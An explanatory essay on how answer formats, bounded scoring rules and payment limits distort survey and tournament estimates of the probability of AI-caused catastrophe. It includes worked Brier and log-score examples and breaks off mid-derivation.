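# How bounded scoring ranges distort estimates of extreme AI risk

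## Small probabilities, proper scores and the kinds of bound

Estimates of extreme AI risk are the probabilities people give that artificial intelligence will cause an outcome such as human extinction or the death of a large part of humanity. The only way to get these estimates is to ask people, and whoever asks must decide which answers to allow, how to score them and what to pay for them. Each decision sets a limit that can change the resulting estimate.

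One forecaster might believe that AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this century, while another believes the chance is 3%. The questioner wants to learn exactly those two numbers. Most of the trouble arises because they differ by a factor of 300 but are less than three percentage points apart, both near the bottom of a scale from 0 to 100%.

Neither figure is far-fetched. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 3%. The median for superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records on ordinary questions, was 0.38%.

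### Who asks, and what for

Journalists ask people for their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, usually called p(doom). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several of these figures, including 10 to 20% from the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. That same week, an Anthropic researcher publicly gave a figure above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). As Scribner notes, some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Hinton called such figures wild guesses.

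Researchers ask experts to estimate extreme risks in order to set priorities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks to help decision-makers allocate finite resources. They used a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. On average, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Neil Thompson, one of the study's leaders, says in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that people would treat that level of risk as intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published estimates for dangers that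 could end civilisation or humanity. They think anyone who has to choose which risks to work on, or trade one risk against another, cannot avoid using numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that whether the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters depends on how a policymaker uses the estimate. Often the estimate only signals that some group of experts is worried, and its exact value hardly matters. In a cost-benefit calculation it matters enormously, because with 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody should base policy on such estimates. One can agree with them and still want to know how much of an estimate came from the forecaster rather than from the form used to collect it.

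Forecasters may also be tempted to inflate their figures on purpose. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, imagine policymakers who ignore risks below some threshold, say 1%. They recommend educating the policymakers rather than changing the forecasts, because a forecast distorted for a good cause soon loses credibility.

### Why honest reporting can pay

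A probability report, r, is the probability a forecaster states, which can differ from p, the probability they believe. Odds express p as the ratio p/(1 − p), so 3% becomes 3 to 97, or about 1 to 32, and 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 to 9,999. Odds and probability are nearly equal when the probability is small, but they diverge near certainty. Yampolskiy's 99.99% has odds of 9,999 to 1, and it is as far from certainty as 1 in 10,000 is from impossibility.

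A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecaster's report and the outcome into a score. A naive rule sets the score equal to the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. *Scores FAQ*, a guide from the forecasting website Metaculus, uses a fair die to show why this rule fails. The forecaster believes, correctly, that the next roll has a one in six chance of being a six. The table gives the average score for three possible reports under the naive rule and two better ones.

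| Report | Naive score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.153 | −0.54 |
| 1 in 6 | 0.72 | 0.139 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.157 | −0.50 |

Under the naive rule, the forecaster expects a better score from reporting 5% than from reporting their actual belief, and a better score still from reporting zero. For a belief p and a report r, the expected score is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r), which falls as r rises whenever p is below one half. A forecaster who believes 3% and one who believes 1 in 10,000 would therefore both report zero, and the questioner could not tell them apart.

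A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get a better expected score by reporting what they believe than by reporting anything else. If the honest report only had to tie for best, a rule that gives every report a score of zero would qualify, as Neyman (2024) points out in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, (r − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. (Some authors add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles everything.) Its expected value is

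p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change the last term. The term (r − p)² is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the best expected score.

The log score is ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not. Higher is better, and the score is never above zero but has no lower limit. Its expected value, p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), has the slope p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r) with respect to r. The slope is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above p, so the expected score peaks at r = p, and the forecaster again does best by reporting their true belief.

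The Brier and log scores penalise misreporting differently. Neyman gives a geometric picture that covers every proper rule. An honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against their belief with higher as better, forms a curve that bends upwards. A forecaster who believes p but reports r gets, on average, the height at p of the straight line that touches the curve at r. That line runs below the curve, and the gap at p is the expected loss from misreporting. For the Brier score the loss is (r − p)², which depends only on the absolute difference between r and p. For the log score it is p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)), which depends on the ratios between the believed and reported probabilities.

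Someone who believes 3% but reports 1 in 10,000 loses 0.0009 on the Brier score, about a fifteenth of what the die forecaster loses by saying 5%. On the log score, they lose 0.14 for the same understatement, about one and a half times the die forecaster's 0.09. Honest reporting still gets a better expected Brier score, but only slightly, which is why Neyman recommends the log score to a questioner who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

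All of this assumes that forecasters are trying to maximise their expected score. A scoring rule is *proper* if honesty gives the best expected score, and *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) makes explicit that this presupposes an expert who maximises expected utility. A forecaster may instead want to look sensible, win a contest or alarm a minister.

### Four places for a bound

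"The scale stops at 1%" can describe four quite different arrangements.

| Where the bound sits | Example | Which way it can push a report |
|---|---|---|
| On the answer scale | A form with no answer between 0 and 1% | Up to the lowest non-zero answer, or down to zero |
| On the score | A cap on what a forecaster can lose on one question | Towards zero for an unlikely event, towards 100% for a near-certain one |
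| On the range of a quantity | A question about deaths whose top category starts at 1 million | Down, if forecasters squeeze the worst cases into the range; up, if readers take the top category for extinction |
| On the worlds in which anyone collects | A prize that arrives only if humanity survives | Down, towards zero |

One survey can contain several of these bounds at once, and fixing one leaves the others in place. The Delphi study, for example, has a bound on its answer scale. Experts allocated 100 points across five levels of severity, according to the question wording published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. An expert who works in whole points cannot express a probability of 1 in 10,000 and has to assign either zero points or one point, which is 100 times too high.

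The width of the top severity level is a separate problem. The level begins at 1 million deaths, 100 billion dollars of damage, or comparable harm to society, but it also includes extinction, which would mean roughly 8,000 times that many deaths. Letting experts use hundredths of a point would fix the rounding but would not separate extinction from these smaller harms. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes in the definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line. They also warn that the harms listed within a level may not be equivalent, since a permanent authoritarian regime might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. Their "more than 10%" therefore covers a very wide range of outcomes and does not measure the same thing as Hinton's 10 to 20%.

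A bounded score can still be proper, as the Brier score is with its maximum of 1. Problems arise when an organiser caps the losses under a rule that otherwise has no limit on them. Once a forecast is low enough to reach the cap, lowering it further adds no penalty if the event happens and slightly improves the score if it does not, so the forecaster has a reason to keep lowering it. Limiting the permitted answers has the opposite effect. Metaculus accepts nothing below 0.1% on yes/no questions, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 1 in 10,000 has to report a higher one.

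### Distorted beliefs, distorted reports and censored reports

Suppose a data set contains the answer "1%" from someone whose estimate before being asked was 1 in 10,000. This can happen in three ways.

The question may have changed the person's mind, so that they now really believe 1% and the data contain a distorted belief. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recall an old finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people give too much weight to tiny probabilities when a question draws attention to them, and otherwise too little or none. The answer format can have an effect of its own. In a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, wrote that the size of this effect in a public survey had surprised the organisers, though it probably mattered less for experts and superforecasters.

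Alternatively the person still believes 1 in 10,000 and writes 1% because it pays better, or looks more responsible. That is a distorted report.

A person may report 1% because it was the lowest answer on the form and the closest to their actual estimate. Statisticians call this censoring. A censored report loses information but isn't false, provided the reader knows where the limit was and takes the entry to mean "1% or less".

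The remedies have little in common. An analyst can deal with censoring afterward, because an answer at the limit still shows which side of it the belief is on. Distorted reports require different incentives, and later analysis can't help if the incentives led everyone to give the same answer. If the belief itself is distorted, there may be no original estimate left to recover, and the respondent may never have had a firm number before being asked.

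Censoring distorts estimates when someone averages the limits as though they were beliefs. Suppose nine forecasters believe the probability is 0.01% and a tenth believes it is 10%. If the lowest allowed answer is 1%, the mean rises from 1.0% to 1.9%, and the median rises a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%. If most of the ten had believed more than 1%, the median would not have changed. Using the median, which is usually recommended because it resists extreme answers, therefore doesn't prevent distortion when the lowest allowed answer is above what the typical forecaster believes.

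### One trial, no feedback, nobody to collect

Beard and colleagues distinguish probability as a frequency in repeated trials from probability as a degree of belief. A die roll has both, and anyone who doubts the frequency can roll again, but human extinction has only the second. They quote Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions do not allow experimental checks, "at least not more than once". Historical records are also of limited help, because an event that would have left no observers cannot appear in them, however likely it was.

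The spread of the estimates doesn't reveal a bound either. Beard and colleagues describe two assessments of the danger of a pandemic starting with laboratory research on influenza. Both used the same simple model, but their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. If a form shifted everyone's answer tenfold, the shift could go unnoticed amid disagreement that large.

On ordinary questions, a forecaster's track record would eventually expose the error, but for very small probabilities this would take far more forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts with the log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better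 forecaster comes out ahead. Those totals are so large mainly because they assume that the two answer different questions, so luck outweighs the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests that something like 100,000 would be enough under either rule, of which about 1,000 would concern events less likely than 1%. But nobody has a record of 1,000 resolved questions about catastrophes that unlikely.

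Scoring also fails for extinction because no one would be left to record the outcome or to pay or receive a reward. A proper score encourages honest forecasts by penalizing low reports more if the event happens and high reports more if it does not. Removing the extinction branch from the expected Brier score leaves (1 − p)r², which is smallest at r = 0 for every belief short of certainty. A forecaster who believes the risk is 3% and one who believes it is 1 in 10,000 would then both report zero, as they did under the naive rule. The problem is less extreme for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because most forecasters would live to collect their payment, if anyone were still able and willing to pay them.

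## Choosing the scale on which people answer

Most forms about AI risk ask forecasters for a percentage. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, uses typical wording. It asked respondents for a number between 0% and 100%, where 0% meant certainty that the event would never occur. Someone who thinks the probability is 1 in 10,000 and answers in whole numbers has to choose between 0% and 1%, like the experts who spread 100 points for Saeri and colleagues. On this form, answering 0% would also mean falsely claiming certainty. If the form accepts decimals, they could enter 0.01%, but they would have to think of doing so and put the zeros in the right place.

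It is useful to know any format's smallest easy answer, which is the lowest answer above zero that a respondent can give without extra effort, such as typing decimals. The largest easy answer below certainty also matters, for respondents who think catastrophe is very likely.

| Format | Smallest easy answer above zero | How a belief of 1 in 10,000 comes out | Largest easy answer below certainty |
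|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage, whole numbers | 1% | 0% or 1% | 99% |
| Slider with a stop at each percentage point | 1% | 0% or 1% | 99% |
| Five equal bins, read at their midpoints | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| "1 in X", whole numbers | None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| "X in 100,000", whole numbers | 1 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 | 99,999 in 100,000 |
| List of comparison risks | The rarest risk listed | The nearest risk listed | The commonest risk listed |

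A slider is slightly worse than a text box because nobody can type a decimal into it. Even a slider that moves smoothly is limited by the number of pixels on the screen. If a bar from 0% to 100% is 500 pixels long, each pixel covers 0.2 percentage points, and 1 in 10,000 is a twentieth of a pixel from the end.

A "1 in X" scale lets respondents give arbitrarily small probabilities, since they can always add another zero to X. But if X must be a whole number, the scale has no values between 1 in 2 and 1 in 1, so a respondent who thinks the chance is 70% has to answer either 50% or 100%. This gap hardly matters for risks as small as lightning strikes, but some respondents put AI risk well above 50%.

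### From 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its 2022 tournament. Most came from the UK and the US, according to Williams. They answered in percentages, and their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between the medians of the superforecasters and the experts, who gave 1% and 6% respectively for extinction from any cause. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that he at first wondered whether the institute had learned anything by asking the specialists.

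The institute then showed the same people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to estimate the risks again by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

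The first median fell from 5% (1 in 20) by a factor of 750,000, and the second fell from 2% (1 in 50) by a factor of 600,000. In expected deaths, the second fell from 160 million to about 270. The institute and its respondents exchanged no argument about AI that could account for these drops.

The median for AI stayed at roughly the same fraction of the median for all causes, 40% on the first form and 50% on the second. This is only a hint, because a ratio of medians from two separate questions can differ from the ratio in a typical respondent's answers. But it suggests that the respondents had some view of how AI compares with other dangers and almost none of how large any of them is.

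The institute's second form introduced both a new answer scale and ten examples, several of them very unlikely events, so it's unclear which change caused the result. Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed. One thought the scale was responsible, because people see percentages in election forecasts, where the numbers run from about 5 to 95, and see "1 in X" in lotteries. Another offered to bet that a list of very rare events would lower answers more than a change of notation would.

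An experiment with four groups would settle the bet. The institute already has results for two of them, percentages without examples and "1 in X" with examples. The other two groups would answer in percentages after seeing rare examples (such as lightning at 0.0003%) and in "1 in X" after seeing none. A reader suggested a useful variant of the last group, in which people see only fairly common examples, such as a die landing on five or the 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident.

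The closest existing evidence is older and concerns ordinary hazards. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) reports three experiments in which people estimated the probability of unlikely hazards on different scales, including "1 in X" and "X in 100,000". Before answering, some participants in the first experiment saw a risk ladder, a chart that ranks familiar hazards by how likely they are. In the other two experiments, some participants saw a set of comparison risks instead.

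The scale strongly affected the size of people's estimates. Neither the ladder nor the comparisons weakened this effect or made the estimates agree more closely with people's ratings on other kinds of scale. The comparisons did tend to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, but they changed estimates of more common hazards less.

If the same holds for extinction, both changes probably contributed to the institute's result, with the examples lowering the answers further than the scale would have alone. Adding examples to a percentage form would therefore not remove the distortion the form causes. But death by lightning, unlike extinction, has a true rate against which a respondent's error can be measured, and the 2015 experiments give no reason to expect either the scale or the examples to shift answers by six orders of magnitude.

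### What a tiny number means to the person who writes it

Karger's team also tried removing the rarest examples from the list, and several respondents then chose the lowest number still on it. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these people may be badly calibrated or may be trying to say that the risk is very low. He said he isn't sure how their answers should change his views.

The second reading is quite plausible. Many people may think of AI extinction as something like "extremely unlikely but not impossible" and then look for a number that fits. In percentages, 1% seems to fit. Beside a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, 1 in 100 sounds alarming, so people with the same opinion answer 1 in several million. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI extinction. When asked whether that meant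 zero, Khan said it was not zero, maybe 15%.

On this view, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is the public's belief, and the lower figure should not be treated as the corrected one. A sceptic about AI risk may be tempted to treat it that way because the second form looks more careful. That form does give respondents information that the first lacks, but it also strongly suggests what sort of number to enter.

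Comparisons can improve estimates when respondents know something about the risks being compared. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez, the host, for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. Karger then mentioned that the chance of death by lightning is about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that allergic reactions must be more common than fatal lightning strikes and raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the actual figure of around 1 in 50,000. The comparison helped because Rodriguez knew something about allergies and lightning. Hardly anyone has comparable knowledge about whether AI is more or less likely to end humanity than a given baby is to become president, so that comparison only shows respondents what small probabilities look like, without informing them about the risk from AI.

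### Would experts move as far?

The figures that reach policymakers come mostly from experts, so a large effect on the public may not matter much. One institute employee thought experts were less affected because most of them had already thought about the topic and formed a view before answering. The employee thought superforecasters were also less affected, because they work with probabilities all the time and should find it easier than the public to see that 0.1% and 1 in 1,000 are the same.

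A reader accepted both points but replied that a drop smaller than the public's could still be enormous. Suppose the new form lowered the superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, compared with nearly six for the public. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' from 3% to about 1 in 330,000. The well-known gap between the two groups would disappear and even reverse slightly. This example is made up, but nobody has measurements that rule it out.

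Some indirect evidence supports the employee's view that superforecasters can use the bottom of a percentage scale. In the tournament, their median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million, and people who enter that plainly don't treat 1% as the lowest possible answer. Among their non-zero answers for 2100, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest. But this doesn't show that the typical superforecaster, who said 0.38%, would have written 1 in 260 on the other form.

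AI researchers are quite sensitive to wording. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some researchers for the probability that AI would reach a milestone by a given year, and others for the year by which the probability would reach a given level. Both versions elicit points on the same curve, so they should produce consistent answers. The answers differed on every prediction question in the survey, and in the pilot studies as well. This is evidence about dates rather than tiny probabilities, but it shows that expertise does not make people immune to the form of a question.

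The institute knows about the gap. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better ways of eliciting low-probability forecasts as one of five topics for later research. In September 2024, Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the second form on experts or superforecasters. Pavel Atanasov, a collaborator, was leading a large experiment on low and middling probabilities, using questions with known answers, such as the chance of being killed by lightning or a falling fridge. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not know whether that would remain true. No replication with AI experts seems to have appeared by late 2026.

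### How much rounding loses

People round their estimates even when the form lets them be precise. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. About half of the forecasts (49%) were multiples of ten percentage points, and another 25% were other multiples of five. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 100% made up 19% of the total.

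Friedman and colleagues tested whether the finer distinctions carried information by dividing the scale into seven equal bins, as one set of US intelligence guidelines does, replacing each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and rescoring the forecasts. Every forecast from 0 to 14% became about 7%. In that lowest bin, superforecasters' Brier scores became 86% worse on average and 32% worse on the median question. Around the middle of the scale, their scores became less than 2% worse on average.

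Under the Brier score, a forecaster who correctly believes an event has a 1% chance expects a score of 0.0099. Rounding the forecast to about 7% adds the square of the difference, about 0.0038, which makes the expected score 38% worse. If the correct belief is 0.1%, the same rounding makes the expected score six times as large. The absolute loss is small in both cases, but it is large relative to a good forecaster's expected score, which is close to zero on such questions.

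The results were less clear for forecasters as a whole. Rounding their lowest forecasts to 7% made their Brier scores 3.4% worse on average but 0.5% better on the median question. Under the log score, rounding improved both figures, the median by 7.5%. Many forecasters had evidently been too sure that unlikely events would not happen, and a form that did not accept answers near zero would have improved their scores.

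This complicates a remark Friedman made to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum about a paper led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers. Friedman said that precise numbers bring especially large gains in accuracy for very rare events, such as mass atrocities. The superforecasters' results fit that claim well, but the other forecasters' results do not, and most people who answer surveys about AI risk are not superforecasters.

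Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many equal bins each person could use before further precision stopped helping. The average superforecaster could use about 11. Education and numeracy scores predicted almost nothing once the analysis controlled for accuracy, while an hour's training in probabilistic reasoning added a little over half a bin. This evidence supports the claim that superforecasters handle fine distinctions unusually well, but not the idea that a doctorate in machine learning would have the same effect.

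These results don't extend to the very low probabilities that matter most here. The lowest of 11 equal bins runs from 0 to 9%, so it contains both 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. If the true probability is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 0.01% has an expected Brier score less than a tenth of one per cent worse than one who says 0.1%, a difference that no tournament of this size could detect. In the log-score check, Friedman and colleagues had to replace forecasts of 0 with 1%, because a forecast of 0 earns an infinite penalty if the event happens. The forecasters also all used the same scale, so the study compares their precise answers with rounded versions of the same answers and can't show what they would have said on a different scale. The study is good evidence against crude bins, but whether anyone can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000 is still an open question.

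### Fourteen options below 10%, two above 90%

Bins can avoid the 1% floor if the designer makes the low ones narrow enough. One survey did this by asking respondents which of 33 percentages was closest to their estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The list rose by factors of ten from 0.0001% to 0.1%, then included 0.5% and every whole percentage from 1% to 10%, and continued in steps of five percentage points to 100%.

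*Existential risk from AI survey results* reports a survey that had asked for a number, and its organiser objected to this layout. The layout had fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, one of which was 100%, an answer that people who take probability seriously are reluctant to give. Having so many options at the bottom would lead respondents to think that low answers were normal. The low options also came first, and on the organiser's screen it took three pages of scrolling to reach 65% or 80%, although the organiser doubted that the order made much difference.

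The complaint about asymmetry is correct. Someone who thinks the probability is 1% can choose exactly that, while someone who thinks it is 99% has to choose between 95% and 100%. The middle option of the 33 is 20%, so respondents who clicked at random would produce a median of about 20%, compared with 50% for a list in even steps from 0 to 100%. Unsure respondents who drift towards the middle of the list would also give lower answers than they would on an evenly spaced one.

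But evenly spaced options are no more neutral. They offer nothing between 0 and 5%, and they suggest that the interesting disagreements are between 40% and 60%. Every list reflects a guess about where the answers will be. The critic's own solution, an empty box, removes the list's cues but brings back the habit of answering in whole percentages. A list could mirror its low options at the top, with 99%, 99.9% and so on, which would answer the complaint about asymmetry but make the list longer. The designer could also show half the respondents the list in reverse, which has no downside and would show whether the order matters.

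The layout's effect on people's answers is unknown because nobody gave the two versions to comparable groups. Comparing separate surveys doesn't isolate it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event to place the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment in one of several bins, and the median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60% bin. AI researchers who had answered a very similar question in 2023 with a free number gave a median of 5%. Bins may have contributed to the gap, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk, its question contained an extra word about unimpeded development, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. The paper lists all of these as possible reasons, but its data can't separate their effects.

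A bin's width matters as well as its position. If the bottom bin runs from 0 to 20% and the analyst records every answer in it as 10%, a respondent who puts the risk at 1 in a million counts the same as one who puts it at 19%, and the first adds 10 percentage points to the sum used to calculate the mean. Publishing the number of people in each bin at least lets readers see how much of an average comes from midpoints.

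### Asking in two formats

No format is neutral, and nobody knows how far experts' answers move between formats, so an organiser can measure the effect within the survey by randomly assigning respondents to different formats. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) used a similar design. It asked half of the respondents for probabilities for fixed years and the other half for years for fixed probabilities, and kept each person to one version throughout to limit confusion. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey explains that a randomly chosen group is still an unbiased sample of the larger one, which answers the common worry that dividing the sample makes each half unrepresentative.

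For a survey about extreme AI risk the procedure could run as follows.

1. Write one question, with the same event and the same deadline for everyone. Prepare a percentage form that accepts decimals and shows how to enter them, and a "1 in X" form that lets people who think the event more likely than not answer "1 in X that it does *not* happen".
2. Assign respondents to the forms at random. Give both groups the same comparison risks or give them to neither. With enough people, use all four combinations of form and examples.
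3. Put a few hazards with known rates on both forms. If one group is much closer to the truth about bee stings and bicycle accidents, that is some reason to prefer its form, though only some, as extinction has no base rate.
4. Ask anyone who enters 0 whether they mean impossible or merely too small for the form.
5. Publish the median and the full spread for each form, along with the share of people who gave its smallest easy answer.

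Expert panels are small, but the effect may be large enough for them to detect. Suppose individual answers typically vary by two orders of magnitude around the average, which is plausible given how widely the tournament's forecasts spread. With 80 experts, as in the 2022 tournament, 40 would answer each form, and the difference between the two averages, taken on a logarithmic scale, would have a margin of error of just under one order of magnitude. A survey of this size would miss a doubling, but it would probably detect a thirtyfold shift and almost certainly detect a thousandfold one.

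The organiser can learn more from the same people by asking them again later on the other form. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, which compared two ways of forecasting quantities. Participants answered the same two sets of questions in the first and last of five surveys, with the formats reversed, and answered different questions in between. Asking each person on both forms removes differences between individuals from the comparison. However, respondents may remember their first answer and convert it to the other form, which would make the effect of the form look smaller than it is, so the first round should remain the main result.

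If the experts' medians are 3% on one form and 1 in 30,000 on the other, both should appear in the headline. Averaging them would produce a figure that neither group gave, and it would depend almost entirely on whether the analyst averaged percentages or logarithms. Karger advises people choosing between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.3% to run their calculation with each number, and to be less sure of their decision if it changes. The same advice applies here.

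## Choosing the score and its limits

Even if a form accepts 1 in 10,000, scoring gives a forecaster who believes that number little reason to enter it. The incentive is the score they expect to lose by entering a different number, and that loss is tiny near the bottom of the scale.

A forecaster who believes the probability of extinction from AI is 3% but reports 0.4% increases their expected loss by 0.026², or about 0.0007, under the Brier score and by about 0.035 under the log score. Statisticians call the log-score increase the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief and the report. The two probabilities are roughly the medians of the AI experts and the superforecasters, respectively, in the 2022 tournament.

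The two losses are in different units, so it helps to compare each with the loss from an ordinary mistake. Someone who believes 50% and reports 55% loses 0.0025 on the Brier score and 0.005 on the log score. The Brier score therefore penalizes this five-point error nearly four times as much as understating the risk of extinction more than sevenfold, while the log score penalizes the extinction error about seven times as much as the five-point error.

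A forecaster who is judged by Brier score and has one spare hour should therefore spend it on the coin flip. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue a related point about tests of AI systems in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, that the Brier score puts too much weight on questions about events with a high base rate.

### The most a bounded payment can do

A different formula can improve on the Brier score, but only up to a limit. Suppose a proper score pays a forecaster in dollars, and its highest and lowest payments differ by M. The forecaster believes an event has probability p but is considering reporting zero.

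Suppose an event has probability p, and no two payments under a proper score differ by more than M. If the event happens, a forecaster who reported zero loses at most M compared with any other report. If it doesn't happen, they lose nothing, because a proper score must make zero the best report for someone certain that the event won't happen. The expected loss from reporting zero is therefore at most p × M.

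With a range of $1,000, the limit is 10 cents for a belief of 1 in 10,000 and $30 for a belief of 3%.

The Brier score falls far short of this limit. If a forecaster receives $1,000 times one minus their Brier score, reporting zero when they believe the probability is p lowers their expected payment by $1,000 × p². That is 90 cents for a belief of 3% and a thousandth of a cent for a belief of 1 in 10,000. A designer could approach the 10-cent limit for a belief of 1 in 10,000 only by using almost the whole $1,000 to separate zero from 1 in 10,000, leaving almost nothing to separate 1 in 10,000 from 50%.

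Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that any bounded proper score can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The organiser can also rescale it upwards and pay more, but the sums soon become impractically large. If a forecaster believes the risk is 1 in 10,000, making a dishonest report of zero cost them $10 in expectation requires a range of at least $100,000, and a billion dollars with the Brier score. Witkowski and colleagues add that organisers outside experimental labs rarely pay people according to their scores and mostly give prizes to whoever ranks highest, which distorts reports in a different way.

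Forecasters may still be honest about very small probabilities. Superforecasters gave a median of 1 in a million for AI extinction by 2030, even though they had almost nothing to gain from choosing that number over zero. But honest answers at that level depend much more on the forecasters' conscientiousness than on the score.

### Telling 3% from 0.4% by results

Outcomes give equally weak feedback. On a long run of independent questions about different dangers, one forecaster might always say 3% and another always 0.4%. A likelihood ratio compares the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred, and a ratio of 20 to 1 is fairly strong evidence for one forecaster over the other.

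Each event that happens moves the ratio towards the 3% forecaster by a factor of 7.5, while each one that doesn't happen moves it towards the 0.4% forecaster by a factor of only 1.027. If 3% is right, the natural logarithm of the ratio grows by an average of 0.035 per question, the same divergence as before, and takes about 90 questions to reach ln 20, or about 3. If 0.4% is right, the average growth is 0.018 and reaching that threshold takes about 160 questions. A run of 114 questions without an event would also be enough, but one event cancels the evidence from 76 questions without one.

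The difference between the two forecasters' total log scores is exactly the logarithm of this ratio, so the log score uses all the available evidence. That evidence is scarce, so separating 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million takes about 8,300 questions if the higher figure is right and about 32,000 if the lower one is.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 near-term questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Even if one group had forecast 3% and the other 0.4% on every question, 38 questions would be too few to tell which group was more accurate. The tie is therefore weak evidence about which group's extinction forecasts are closer to the true risk.

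### Limiting the report or limiting the penalty

The log score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who reports a probability of zero for an event that then happens. Organisers usually want to prevent this, and can restrict either what a forecaster may enter (a report limit) or what a forecaster may lose (a penalty cap). A lowest entry of 0.1% and a largest penalty of ln 1000, about 6.9, produce the same worst score for an event that happens, but the report limit pushes forecasts of very small probabilities up, while the penalty cap pushes them down.

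A forecaster's expected score rises as the report approaches their belief and falls as it moves away on either side. When reports are limited to a range, a forecaster whose belief lies within it does best by reporting that belief, and one whose belief lies below it does best by entering the lowest number allowed. Forecasters with different beliefs below the range therefore all have reason to enter the same number.

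Metaculus limits forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9% because the log score behind its rankings could otherwise be infinitely negative. On its main scale, a forecast of 50% earns zero and a perfect forecast earns 100, and the limits make −897 the worst possible score. Someone who believes the risk is 1 in a million has to enter at least 0.1%, which is a thousand times too high. At the other end, Yampolskiy's 99.99% would become 99.9%, raising the implied chance of avoiding catastrophe tenfold.

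The forecaster loses very little by this, about 0.001 on the log score for a belief of 1 in a million.

Suppose instead that the organiser accepts any report but never deducts more than L. Of the reports low enough to reach this penalty cap, the best is zero, since going lower adds no penalty. Its expected score is −pL. An honest report has the expected score

p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

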